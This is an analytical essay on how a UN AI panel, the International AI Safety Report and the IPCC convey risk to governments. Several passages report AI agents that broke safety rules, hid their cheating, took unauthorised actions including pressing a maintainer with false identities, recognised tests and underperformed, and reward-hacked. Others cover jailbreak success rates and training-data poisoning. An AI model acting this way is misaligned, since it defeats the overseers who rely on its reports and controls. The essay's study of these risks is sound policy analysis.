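The panel's most effective sentence may be its warning that stopping the agents this time does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones. Officials who hear that a company has closed a breach will naturally move on to other business, and the panel gave them a reason not to. The warning depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure, which the panel explained in a passage that appears in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, and developers can often reduce such errors by making it more competent. But if it is pursuing the wrong goal, greater competence can make matters worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal and at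 hiding what it does.

The same sentence does not show that humans will lose control. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), states that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control and does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. So the panel rejected one argument for doing nothing but did not argue for any particular rule.

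The panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, and presented these approaches to decision-makers as options for responding. In aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses in confidence, and investigators who do not regulate airlines examine accidents. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, Bengio had said before the brief that policy options were missing between evidence and legislation, and that scientists could fill this gap by outlining possible courses of action without choosing among them. Resolution 79/325 left it unclear whether the panel could set out policy options, but it has now done so, and no government appears to have objected publicly.

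A list of options can still favour some answers. Aviation and nuclear power are among the most tightly regulated industries in the world, so a reader will find mostly strict rules there and learn little about what happens when governments leave a technology to its makers. The panel also discussed civil liability and insurance, which makes the list more balanced. Including a sector where regulation had failed or cost more than it was worth would have improved it further.

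In another finding, the panel came closer to saying what governments lack. It wrote that when AI systems fail, the effects can spread to other companies and countries, and that any one organisation or government sees too few incidents to notice all the new patterns. This is a factual claim, which someone could refute by finding a country that sees enough. But any government that wants to spot such patterns early will conclude that it needs information from others, so the panel could lead readers to consider an international reporting system without recommending one.

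The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", which in UN practice means that UN editors have not yet checked the text. It promised to post updated versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones below. This approach let the members publish during High-Level Week and will let readers see later what they changed. But journalists and officials mostly read a document in the week it appears, so a correction in November would reach few of those who read the error in September. The press release shows small signs of haste, such as a repeated sentence. A mistake about the evidence would matter much more, especially in a document that accuses a named company's systems of concealment.

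The panel did not invoke the precautionary principle in its press release or web summary, and the principle does not appear in the passages of the brief that journalists and critics have quoted. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The panel similarly refused to treat uncertainty as reassurance, but it did not judge which measures are worth their cost. That judgement goes beyond reporting findings, and a government that has adopted the principle in its own law can make it for itself.

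### What the press release added

In the press release, the panel offered two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation and immediate lesson" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The "more insidious and grave concern" was that training can now produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel added that this leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Most newspapers quoted the next sentence: "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

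That sentence contradicts the one before it, because a question cannot be open if the answer is that the safeguards are failing. The brief is more careful. It describes failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", and the panel concluded that these show why several layers of safeguards "need to be combined". Combining layers is the traditional model in aviation and cybersecurity, so this passage supports the model that the press release said was unravelling.

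The incident is also weak evidence for the stronger claim that agents like these would defeat properly applied safeguards. Engineers had left basic gaps, so a breach was likely whether or not the claim is true. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach had a 90 per cent chance of happening with agents that could defeat good safeguards and an 80 per cent chance with agents that could not. A reader who was 20 per cent convinced of the claim beforehand should then be about 22 per cent convinced. The change would also be small for any other pair of probabilities that are close together. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a long essay on the summer's events, similarly argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will need investment.

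The agents' efforts to hide their cheating are better evidence for the panel's concern, because many safeguards depend on people noticing what an agent does. The panel also relied on research beyond this incident. It therefore had good grounds for the serious warning that safeguards may stop working, but "is unravelling" is a stronger claim.

Reporters repeated the strongest version. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* attributed the sentence about unravelling to the report instead of the press release. It also wrote that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". The panel had suggested only that AI safety might be becoming a question of collective security as well as corporate governance. UN News reported that the panel "called" for safeguards to be adapted. The nearest source in the press release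 is a quotation from one member, Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering, who said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Common Dreams more accurately attributed the remark to "one expert". A panel that quotes a member's recommendation in its press release should expect some readers to attribute the recommendation to the whole panel.

The same day, three members spoke against alarmist language at an event in New York. AFP had asked about recent statements by former employees of AI companies, including Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, who had claimed that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, the Google DeepMind executive on the panel, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times. Ressa complained that people had long discussed AI risk either as the end of everything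 or as something that didn't matter. Barral has a professional interest in calming fears because her employer builds AI agents, but Bengio agreed that loud warnings invite equally loud denials.

The brief mostly follows their advice. The panel reported extinction as a possibility about which experts disagree, and did not mention it in the press release. "Insidious and grave" and "unravelling" are milder than Coxon's language, but they also got attention. If Bengio is right about shouting, the panel would have done better to centre its publicity on the sentence about false reassurance, which critics would have found much harder to dispute.

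### Was it misalignment or corporate misconduct?

The most detailed criticism came on 6 October from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Tucker and Dignum had already questioned the panel's independence in July. The three argued that the panel had mistaken a company's negligence for a technical mystery. They criticized its choice of case, its framing, its treatment of liability, and its opacity.

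They asked why the panel had taken up this incident first, and why it treated the breach as a problem of agents in particular. They suspected that it was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. Evidence that agents from more than one organisation have gone beyond their tasks weakens this suspicion. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reported that in July, agents under test at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reported that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving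 autonomous agents since 2022.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks. The British testers had also allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do. A database of agent incidents cannot show that agents deserve attention before, say, biased hiring software. The panel did not explain in its press release how it chose the topic, so the critics are right that outsiders cannot check the choice.

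The critics' objection to the framing is partly right. They pointed out that the panel wrote about agents "recognising a safety conflict" and said that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. The panel had cautioned that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" is not on that list, and it attributes a motive. An agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of why it acted, and the Eurasia Review article makes the same point in recommending logs and network records over an agent's own explanation.

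However, the critics went too far when they wrote that the system "didn't fail at all" and did exactly what its makers had built it to do. They argued that developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. This is close to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The panel discussed reward hacking in the brief as one cause of misalignment, so the two sides largely agree on the mechanism and disagree about what to call it and whom to blame.

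The panel did mention the company's responsibility. It wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and the four failures it listed, from network isolation to response, were all matters for OpenAI's staff. In the press release, Bengio listed three conditions for loss of control: an agent must have a misaligned goal, be capable of pursuing it, and work in an environment that lets it do so. OpenAI chose the environment, so it could have removed the third condition. The critics can still fairly say that the panel gave the company's responsibility less prominence than it deserved.

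The available evidence may explain the imbalance. According to OpenAI's summary, METR and Redwood Research investigated "model alignment issues involved in this incident". The account of OpenAI's security came from the company and advisers it worked with. A panel that reviews existing research will write most confidently about what outsiders have examined, and outsiders had examined the agents more than the firm. The panel could have listed this as a gap in the evidence. An independent inquiry into why OpenAI ran these tests under reduced safeguards would be as useful to a regulator as another study of the agents.

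The critics' third complaint was that the panel favoured a technical fix over liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. They argued that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments grounds to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. This is a strong argument, because a court can hold a company responsible for a break-in without deciding whether AI will ever escape human control. The panel did discuss liability, however. It called civil liability "one established way" to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, and listed difficulties: proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for a single firm to cover.

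The last difficulty matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million. Liability alone therefore gives it too little reason to be careful. This problem hardly arises for an incident on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, and liability might work well there. AI as Normal Technology takes a middle position, arguing that policymakers should make companies liable for what their agents do, while recognising that this alone will not prevent further incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models, ITWeb reported.

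Recommending liability would have broken the panel's mandate, but the panel could have compared liability with technical controls on equal terms, giving the evidence for each.

The complaint about opacity is the hardest to answer. Readers know that the UN does not have to approve the panel's findings, but they cannot learn from the press release how the members approved the brief, whether any disagreed, or who wrote the first draft. The panel had at least described its July report as a broad consensus. Such information matters more for the brief, because it was written in haste about a single company and an executive of a rival company sits on the panel. A paragraph on procedure in the next version would supply it.

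### What governments and agencies did next

Guterres issued a statement strongly supporting the brief later on 21 September, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with the panel. He also welcomed a declaration on human control of AI that 22 countries adopted the same day, too soon for the brief to have prompted it. His statement is the clearest case of an official responding to the brief itself.

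Two days later, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security. The Associated Press reported that Bengio attended and that Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the members. The Hindustan Times had reported on 21 September that Altman was due to speak, so the council had arranged the session before the brief appeared, and the brief could at most have informed the discussion. The panel's phrase "collective security" does suit the Security Council, since it usually refers to states treating a threat to one as a threat to all.

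Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC, had an alert about misaligned AI on its website by 24 September. The agency's description of the alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, says the alert includes advice on reducing the risks and does not mention the panel. The word "misalignment" in the title is not evidence that the agency drew on the brief, because CNAS and OpenAI had both used the term for the incident weeks before the brief. *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, in The Straits Times, reports that the agency's annual report, released on 27 October, described new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing". The article links this concern to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and does not mention the UN.

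The American guidance is a better test because its origins are on record. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies advised developers to use independent external auditors, prepare ways to stop an agent quickly, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

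Much of this resembles the brief and came 25 days after it, but the work had begun long before. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces it to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. ExecutiveGov lists the main sources as existing American cybersecurity frameworks and the government's own tests of AI models, and does not name the brief. Officials may have read the brief without citing it, but the evidence so far does not show that the American practices were a response to the panel.

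The agencies' publications also leave open the gap that the panel had identified. The American practices are national and voluntary, and they recommend reporting incidents to government but do not require it. The article in Eurasia Review proposed a short, standard record of each serious incident or near miss, which countries could share without agreeing on the same laws. Guterres raised a similar idea on 23 November at an AI safety summit hosted by the UN and Barbados, where he spoke of sharing lessons from serious incidents and using common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). WAM, the Emirati news agency, reported that he cited technological outages, cyberattacks and warnings from AI developers, but it recorded no mention of the panel.

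The panel has had few formal occasions to press the matter. Its only update to the General Assembly with a public transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026) took place on 19 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the agents. There seems to be no public record of a second update by December 2026. The panel's website lists the 21 September version of its brief as current and has no second brief, so the briefs it promised on the environment, child safety and governance instruments are still to come.

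## The International AI Safety Report: updates between annual editions

The UN panel took the evidence dilemma from an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task) and its risks. Governments agreed to support the work in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissioned it, according to its page on the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio has chaired it from the start and became co-chair of the UN panel more than two years later.

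The writers have full control of the text. An advisory panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN gives only technical feedback on drafts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, states that it "does not recommend specific policies." Bengio called this restriction "a great mandate" at a session of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*.

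*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) made no recommendations and also excluded political, legal and social measures, though it called them "equally important". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the first full edition for focusing on technical ways of reducing risk. The criticism matters because a minister who reads mainly about engineering fixes may conclude that engineers should solve the problem. The report has since begun to describe laws and company policies as well, without saying which ones governments should choose.

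The International AI Safety Report sometimes goes beyond findings and gives advice. In the first full edition, the section on bias says that policymakers "will also need to think about the best ways to involve" vulnerable communities, which is advice about how to make decisions. More often, the report gives conditional findings, such as that managing a loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation". A government can infer from this that waiting may leave too little time to prepare, but it is still free to decide how much to prepare.

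### From one yearly report to three publications in five months

| Publication | Date | Summit that followed within weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Paris |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | None |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | None |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | India |

The yearly schedule caused trouble with the first full edition. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. It did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and it did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach. Bengio added a two-page note at the front telling readers to assume that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed its risks.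 He also used o3 as an example of the evidence dilemma, which this edition set out as a problem for policymakers.

The Key Updates turned this kind of late addition into a separate publication. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes happening within months or sometimes weeks. The update has about 20 pages before the references, while the January edition has more than 200.

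Most of the new findings concerned capabilities. The best models could answer about 26 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, while models from early 2024 had answered less than 5 per cent. The best models could also solve over 60 per cent of the problems in a standard set of software repairs, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. In a year, the tasks that AI systems could complete half the time had grown from those that take a person 18 minutes to those that take over two hours. One study found that models could troubleshoot virus laboratory procedures better than 94 per cent of the experts it tested.

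The update also includes evidence of the models' limits. The best agents completed only 30 per cent of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, and the best model completed 12 per cent of a set of everyday web tasks. Models had probably memorised some of the software problems from their training data. Including these results makes the update more credible, but it also leaves an official unsure how worried to be.

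*International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards in about 17 pages. The writers said they chose the subject then because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently strengthened protections on new models after the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. In January the writers had called risk management techniques "nascent". By November at least 12 companies had published frameworks that describe how they will test and control their most advanced models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

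The update also reported that skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 7 per cent would produce that result. A company could therefore truthfully claim to block 93 per cent of attacks while a skilled attacker who tried ten times still had an even chance of success. The update found, too, that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make the model misbehave in response to particular prompts.

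The second update contains the finding that comes closest to a case for regulation. Most of the companies' frameworks are voluntary, and one study found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. A government that relies on voluntary commitments to prevent theft can see from this that its approach is weak. The update gives no advice, stating that policy recommendations were "outside the scope of this work".

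### What the timing tells a government

A Key Update shows governments that its writers thought some developments too important to leave for the next edition, and its subject shows where the evidence has changed. It does not ask governments to do anything. The first Key Update says that the new capabilities matter to policymakers, who need to understand current AI performance to make informed decisions.

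However, governments can learn something from the timing only if the writers would have published nothing had little changed. Bengio gave a general reason for updates but no criterion, such as a certain size of change, that would lead to another. Only one full edition had been published, so the series had no regular schedule for an update to depart from. If governments come to expect two updates every autumn, they will learn nothing from the appearance of an update and will have to judge from its contents. On the day the update was published, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl made the urgency plainer than the update did in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion article in the online publication Transformer.

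The updates also saved only a modest amount of time. The first update came out about four months before the second full edition, and the second update less than three months before it. An update shortens the wait between a study and a summary that ministers can use, but it doesn't speed up the studies themselves, which take most of the time for subjects such as jobs.

Bengio's standard of proof also limits how strongly an update can warn governments. At the India summit he said that scientists advising policymakers "should only be claiming things that they're totally sure about". Taken literally, this would rule out warnings about risks that are merely plausible. The writers avoid this problem by making claims about the research instead of the risk. They can be sure that "some research shows" AI systems can detect tests, even if that research later turns out to be misleading. But a busy reader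 can easily mistake certainty about what weak evidence shows for certainty about the danger.

### No sign that a government acted on an update

No government or summit appears to have named either Key Update as a reason for a decision. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) republished the November text and named the Australian contributors, but did not act on the findings. For the full edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release, predicted that the report's findings "will inform discussions" at a meeting in India, without recording any decision.

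The second update describes several rules that governments adopted in 2025, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and China's revised safety framework. Those rules came before the update, so it cannot have caused them. The January edition or the interim report may have influenced some of them, but the update contains no evidence of this.

At the session in India, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that policymakers have to turn an understanding of safety into standards, regulations and laws. She described a law Singapore had introduced the year before, which requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. She did not credit the report for it. She also warned that her counterparts in South-East Asia would lose interest if the discussion seemed too theoretical, because their voters were angry about such images.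 She asked whether watermarking, which hides a mark in AI-generated content, was the right approach.

Three months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported in the second update that people can remove or forge watermarks with fairly simple methods. Teo may have known this and still found the choice open, since watermarks can be useful against people who don't bother to remove them. The update gave her evidence of watermarking's weakness, but she still needed a comparison with the alternatives.

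This may be partly because nobody has a duty to receive the updates. Each full edition came out shortly before a government summit, while the updates appeared in months without one. Even the summits have no obligation to respond. The UN panel at least has the yearly Dialogue.

### How the writers recorded one changing risk

The ability of AI systems to tell when they are being tested is a good case for comparing editions, because regulators and companies rely on tests before release. The January 2025 report treated this ability mainly as a future concern. It listed "situational awareness", which includes a system's knowledge of the setting it is operating in, among ten capabilities that might together let AI undermine human control. It said that systems at the time had begun to show "rudimentary" versions of some of these capabilities. Among other evidence, it cited a test commissioned by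 OpenAI, which found that the company's o1 model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, meaning pursuing a goal by evading human oversight.

By October, the first update could cite a small number of studies documenting models that recognised a test and gave answers that could mislead the testers, for example by performing below their ability. It also cautioned that the evidence came mainly from laboratories and that other research had found these abilities too weak to cause harm in practice.

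The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reports in its summary that it "has become more common" for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. It adds that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The subject had appeared in a table of possible abilities a little over a year earlier, and was now in a list of key developments.

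The change is clear, but readers cannot measure it, because "rudimentary", "a small number of studies" and "more common" do not belong to one scale and the 2026 summary gives no rate for any of them. The summary also keeps the conclusion that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. That conclusion rests partly on tests, which the summary says have become less reliable, so readers should have been somewhat less confident in it in 2026 than in 2025, even though the wording had hardly changed.

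Two other comparisons show that a record of change can easily mislead. The October update reports that AI could complete tasks of over two hours, but the February figure was about half an hour. AI had not got worse, because the October figure was for success half the time and the February figure was for tasks completed "reliably", which presumably means a higher success rate. The October update also reports that one system in a competition to find security flaws found 77 per cent of the "synthetic" flaws, meaning those the organisers had planted. The February summary changed this to 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The planted flaws may have been in real programs, but an official would take the second version as stronger evidence that AI can break into the systems a country uses.

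### Evidence from the companies under assessment

Like the UN panel, the writers review published research and cannot demand data. They put an asterisk on every source published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors at such companies, a useful practice that the UN panel could copy. Some of the most important evidence has an asterisk. The evidence that three companies strengthened their safeguards comes from those companies' own documents, as do the figures showing that attacks on models succeed less often than before.

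AI companies also comment on drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, as did civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to accept, and companies can correct technical mistakes that outsiders would miss. But a company can also withhold a bad result, and the report's asterisks mark only published studies.

The report depends on governments too. Its secretariat is based partly in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and partly in Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence, and there is no sign that it has interfered. Still, the report needs a willing sponsor and can lose support. The 2025 advisory panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the 29 countries listed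 in the 2026 edition. Nine of the 12 companies with safety frameworks are American or American-owned, so the panel no longer had a nominee from the government best placed to regulate most of them.

### One chair and two assessments

The 2026 edition narrows its subject to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most advanced AI, partly to complement the broader work of the UN panel. It leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

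In practice, the work of the UN panel and the Safety Report overlaps. The UN panel's first thematic brief covered agents and loss of control, which are clearly within the Safety Report's remit. No Key Update to the 2026 edition appears to have followed the Hugging Face incident, so the UN panel supplied the short assessment that might have been expected from the Safety Report. Nobody has published a rule for which of the two should respond to the next incident.

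Having the same chair makes coordination easier, but it makes agreement between the two less valuable. When the UN panel repeats the evidence dilemma, governments are not getting an independent second opinion, and the two reviews also draw on much of the same research. Bengio said in India that everyone is biased, himself included, and that a group has to catch each person's errors. Each of his groups can do that, and the UN panel has 39 other members who can disagree with him. Governments could see that this check works if the panel published its disagreements, as the report's 2025 edition did when it described how widely experts differ on the likelihood of losing control.

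## The climate panel (IPCC): graded confidence and a report requested by governments

Unlike the UN panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has for more than two decades used a fixed scale to state its confidence in its findings. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to review research on climate change. Its members are governments, and scientists from many countries write its reports. The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the General Assembly later chose very similar wording for AI.

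Two IPCC practices help show governments that a finding may need a response. The panel grades its findings in calibrated language, a set of fixed terms for degrees of confidence and probability. Governments can also request a report on a particular question, as they did for warming of 1.5 °C.

### How IPCC authors grade a sentence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out rules for grading confidence in findings, which the sixth assessment also used. Authors judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then judge the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. They use both judgements to choose a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula connects the steps, and two teams could grade the same evidence differently.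 *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, criticises this reliance on expert judgement and proposes a repeatable process.

Confidence describes how well the evidence supports a finding. When authors know enough to estimate the probability of an outcome, they use a second scale.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
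| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), an IPCC report, states with "high confidence" that warming is "likely" to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continues at the current rate. An author following the rules would start with the evidence. It is robust, because several temperature records exist and the warming that scientists attribute to human activity matches the observed warming to within 20 per cent. Few specialists dispute it, so agreement is also high. Robust evidence and high agreement together justify high confidence.

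Next, the author chooses how precisely to express the finding. The 2010 rules list six situations, from a quantity that scientists hardly understand to one with a full probability distribution. Here the author can give a range of dates, and the rules call for adding a likelihood term if possible. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, so the date has up to about a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range.

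The last part of the sentence is a condition, "if it continues to increase at the current rate", which authors should assess separately. Warming had reached about 1.0 °C by 2017 and was rising by about 0.2 °C per decade, so the remaining 0.5 °C would take about 25 years, until 2042, near the middle of the panel's range of 2030 to 2052. The panel had high confidence in its estimate of the current rate but gave no probability that the rate would continue, because that depends partly on what governments do. A reference after the sentence gives the section of the full report that explains the evidence.

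The rules also say that when nobody can defend a probability, authors should report only the levels of evidence and agreement, and may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. An IPCC author might have added "limited evidence, low agreement" to the UN panel's passage on human extinction from AI. A government would learn little more about the danger from this label this year, but it could easily notice a change to "medium evidence" next year.

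Another rule is that authors should present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and should explain why they are including them. An official who knows this can infer that the experts thought the possible harm too serious to leave out. In practice, authors seem to prefer safer statements. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) notes that the use of high confidence levels has increased since the first assessment in 1990.

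Mastrandrea and colleagues also give advice that would suit any assessment body. They suggest that authors consider stating both sides of a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance of dying and a 90 per cent chance of surviving, because people react differently to the two versions. They also suggest that authors consider writing down their own estimates before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it.

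### How readers understand the words

Readers often misunderstand the scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences, most of them straight from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors intended, and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second group could open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's percentage range beside the term in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

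Among readers whose sentences gave no percentages, the median estimate was 33 per cent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although "very unlikely" is supposed to mean less than 10 per cent. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 per cent. Letting readers consult the table helped only slightly. Putting percentages in the sentences helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 per cent. The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17 per cent, which was still too high.

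The researchers had reworded a few sentences to get enough examples of the rarer terms, which produced confusing double negatives, such as a statement that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would "not" become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, so the double negatives probably do not explain the result.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger experiment with similar results, covering 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. When readers had only the IPCC's table to help them, 19 per cent of their estimates for "very likely" fell within the intended range, compared with 37 per cent when the numbers were in the sentence. *Lost in translation*, a comparison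 of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings. This is relevant to the UN panel, which publishes its summaries in six languages.

If readers move every estimate towards 50 per cent, they will underestimate harms that experts consider very likely and overestimate those they consider very unlikely. A panel that called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" might therefore alarm people more than it meant to, while its warnings about likely harms would sound too weak.

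Some IPCC authors saw no reason to change the method. After the larger study appeared, N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft a summary, said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had raised a serious objection, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma in SciDev.Net. This is weak evidence that the policymakers understood, because people who misread a word usually don't realize it, so they wouldn't object.

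Even IPCC authors have trouble with the scale. Kause and colleagues asked experts working on the sixth assessment what range of probabilities they associated with certain terms. Only half of the ranges given for "likely" with high confidence fell within the official range, and the share fell to 18 per cent for "likely" with medium confidence. The experts gave wider ranges when confidence was lower, although the rules treat confidence and probability as separate. None of these studies tested ministers or their advisers, who may read more carefully than the public, but the results for IPCC authors suggest that expertise is not enough to ensure that readers interpret the terms as intended. A new assessment body would do better to use a simpler scheme and print the percentages in every sentence.

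Budescu would also change the ranges to match how people ordinarily use the words. That would probably reduce misunderstanding, but "very likely" would then mean something different in new reports than in old ones. Printing the percentages avoids this problem.

### Diagrams that show rising risk without a limit

Since its third assessment, in 2001, the IPCC has also summarised climate risks under five "reasons for concern". A diagram has one bar for each. The bar changes colour as global temperature rises, from undetectable risk through moderate and high to very high. Experts judge where each change happens. These were the main transitions in the 1.5 °C report:

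| Reason for concern | Example | Change in risk | Warming | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Coral reefs | High to very high | 1.5–2 °C | High |
| Extreme weather events | Heat waves | Moderate to high | 1–1.5 °C | Medium |
| Distribution of impacts | Harm that falls mostly on particular groups | Moderate to high | 1.5–2 °C | High |
| Global aggregate impacts | Worldwide monetary damage | Moderate to high | 1.5–2.5 °C | Medium |
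| Large-scale singular events | Disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet | Moderate to high | 1–2.5 °C | Medium |

No line in the diagram marks the point at which warming becomes unacceptable. A government that cares mainly about coral reefs and one that cares mainly about worldwide economic damage can agree with every colour and still choose different limits. Calling a risk "high" involves some judgement about how bad the harm is, but the panel keeps the five bars separate instead of adding them into one score, so it does not decide how to weigh coral reefs against lost income.

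Because the categories stay the same from one report to the next, the diagrams also show how the assessed risks have changed. In 2018 the IPCC reported that the assessed risk from warming of up to 2 °C had increased since the previous assessment for four of the five reasons for concern, which gave governments a clear signal without advising them what to do. The International AI Safety Report has no comparable record, and one would be difficult to produce because AI has no single measure like temperature. A panel could plot risk against the length of the tasks that agents complete unaided, but the risk would also depend on safeguards and on who has access.

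### The report that governments asked for

In December 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2 °C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. In the accompanying decision they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission pathways that would lead to it. The IPCC accepted in April 2016, and governments approved the report's summary on 6 October 2018.

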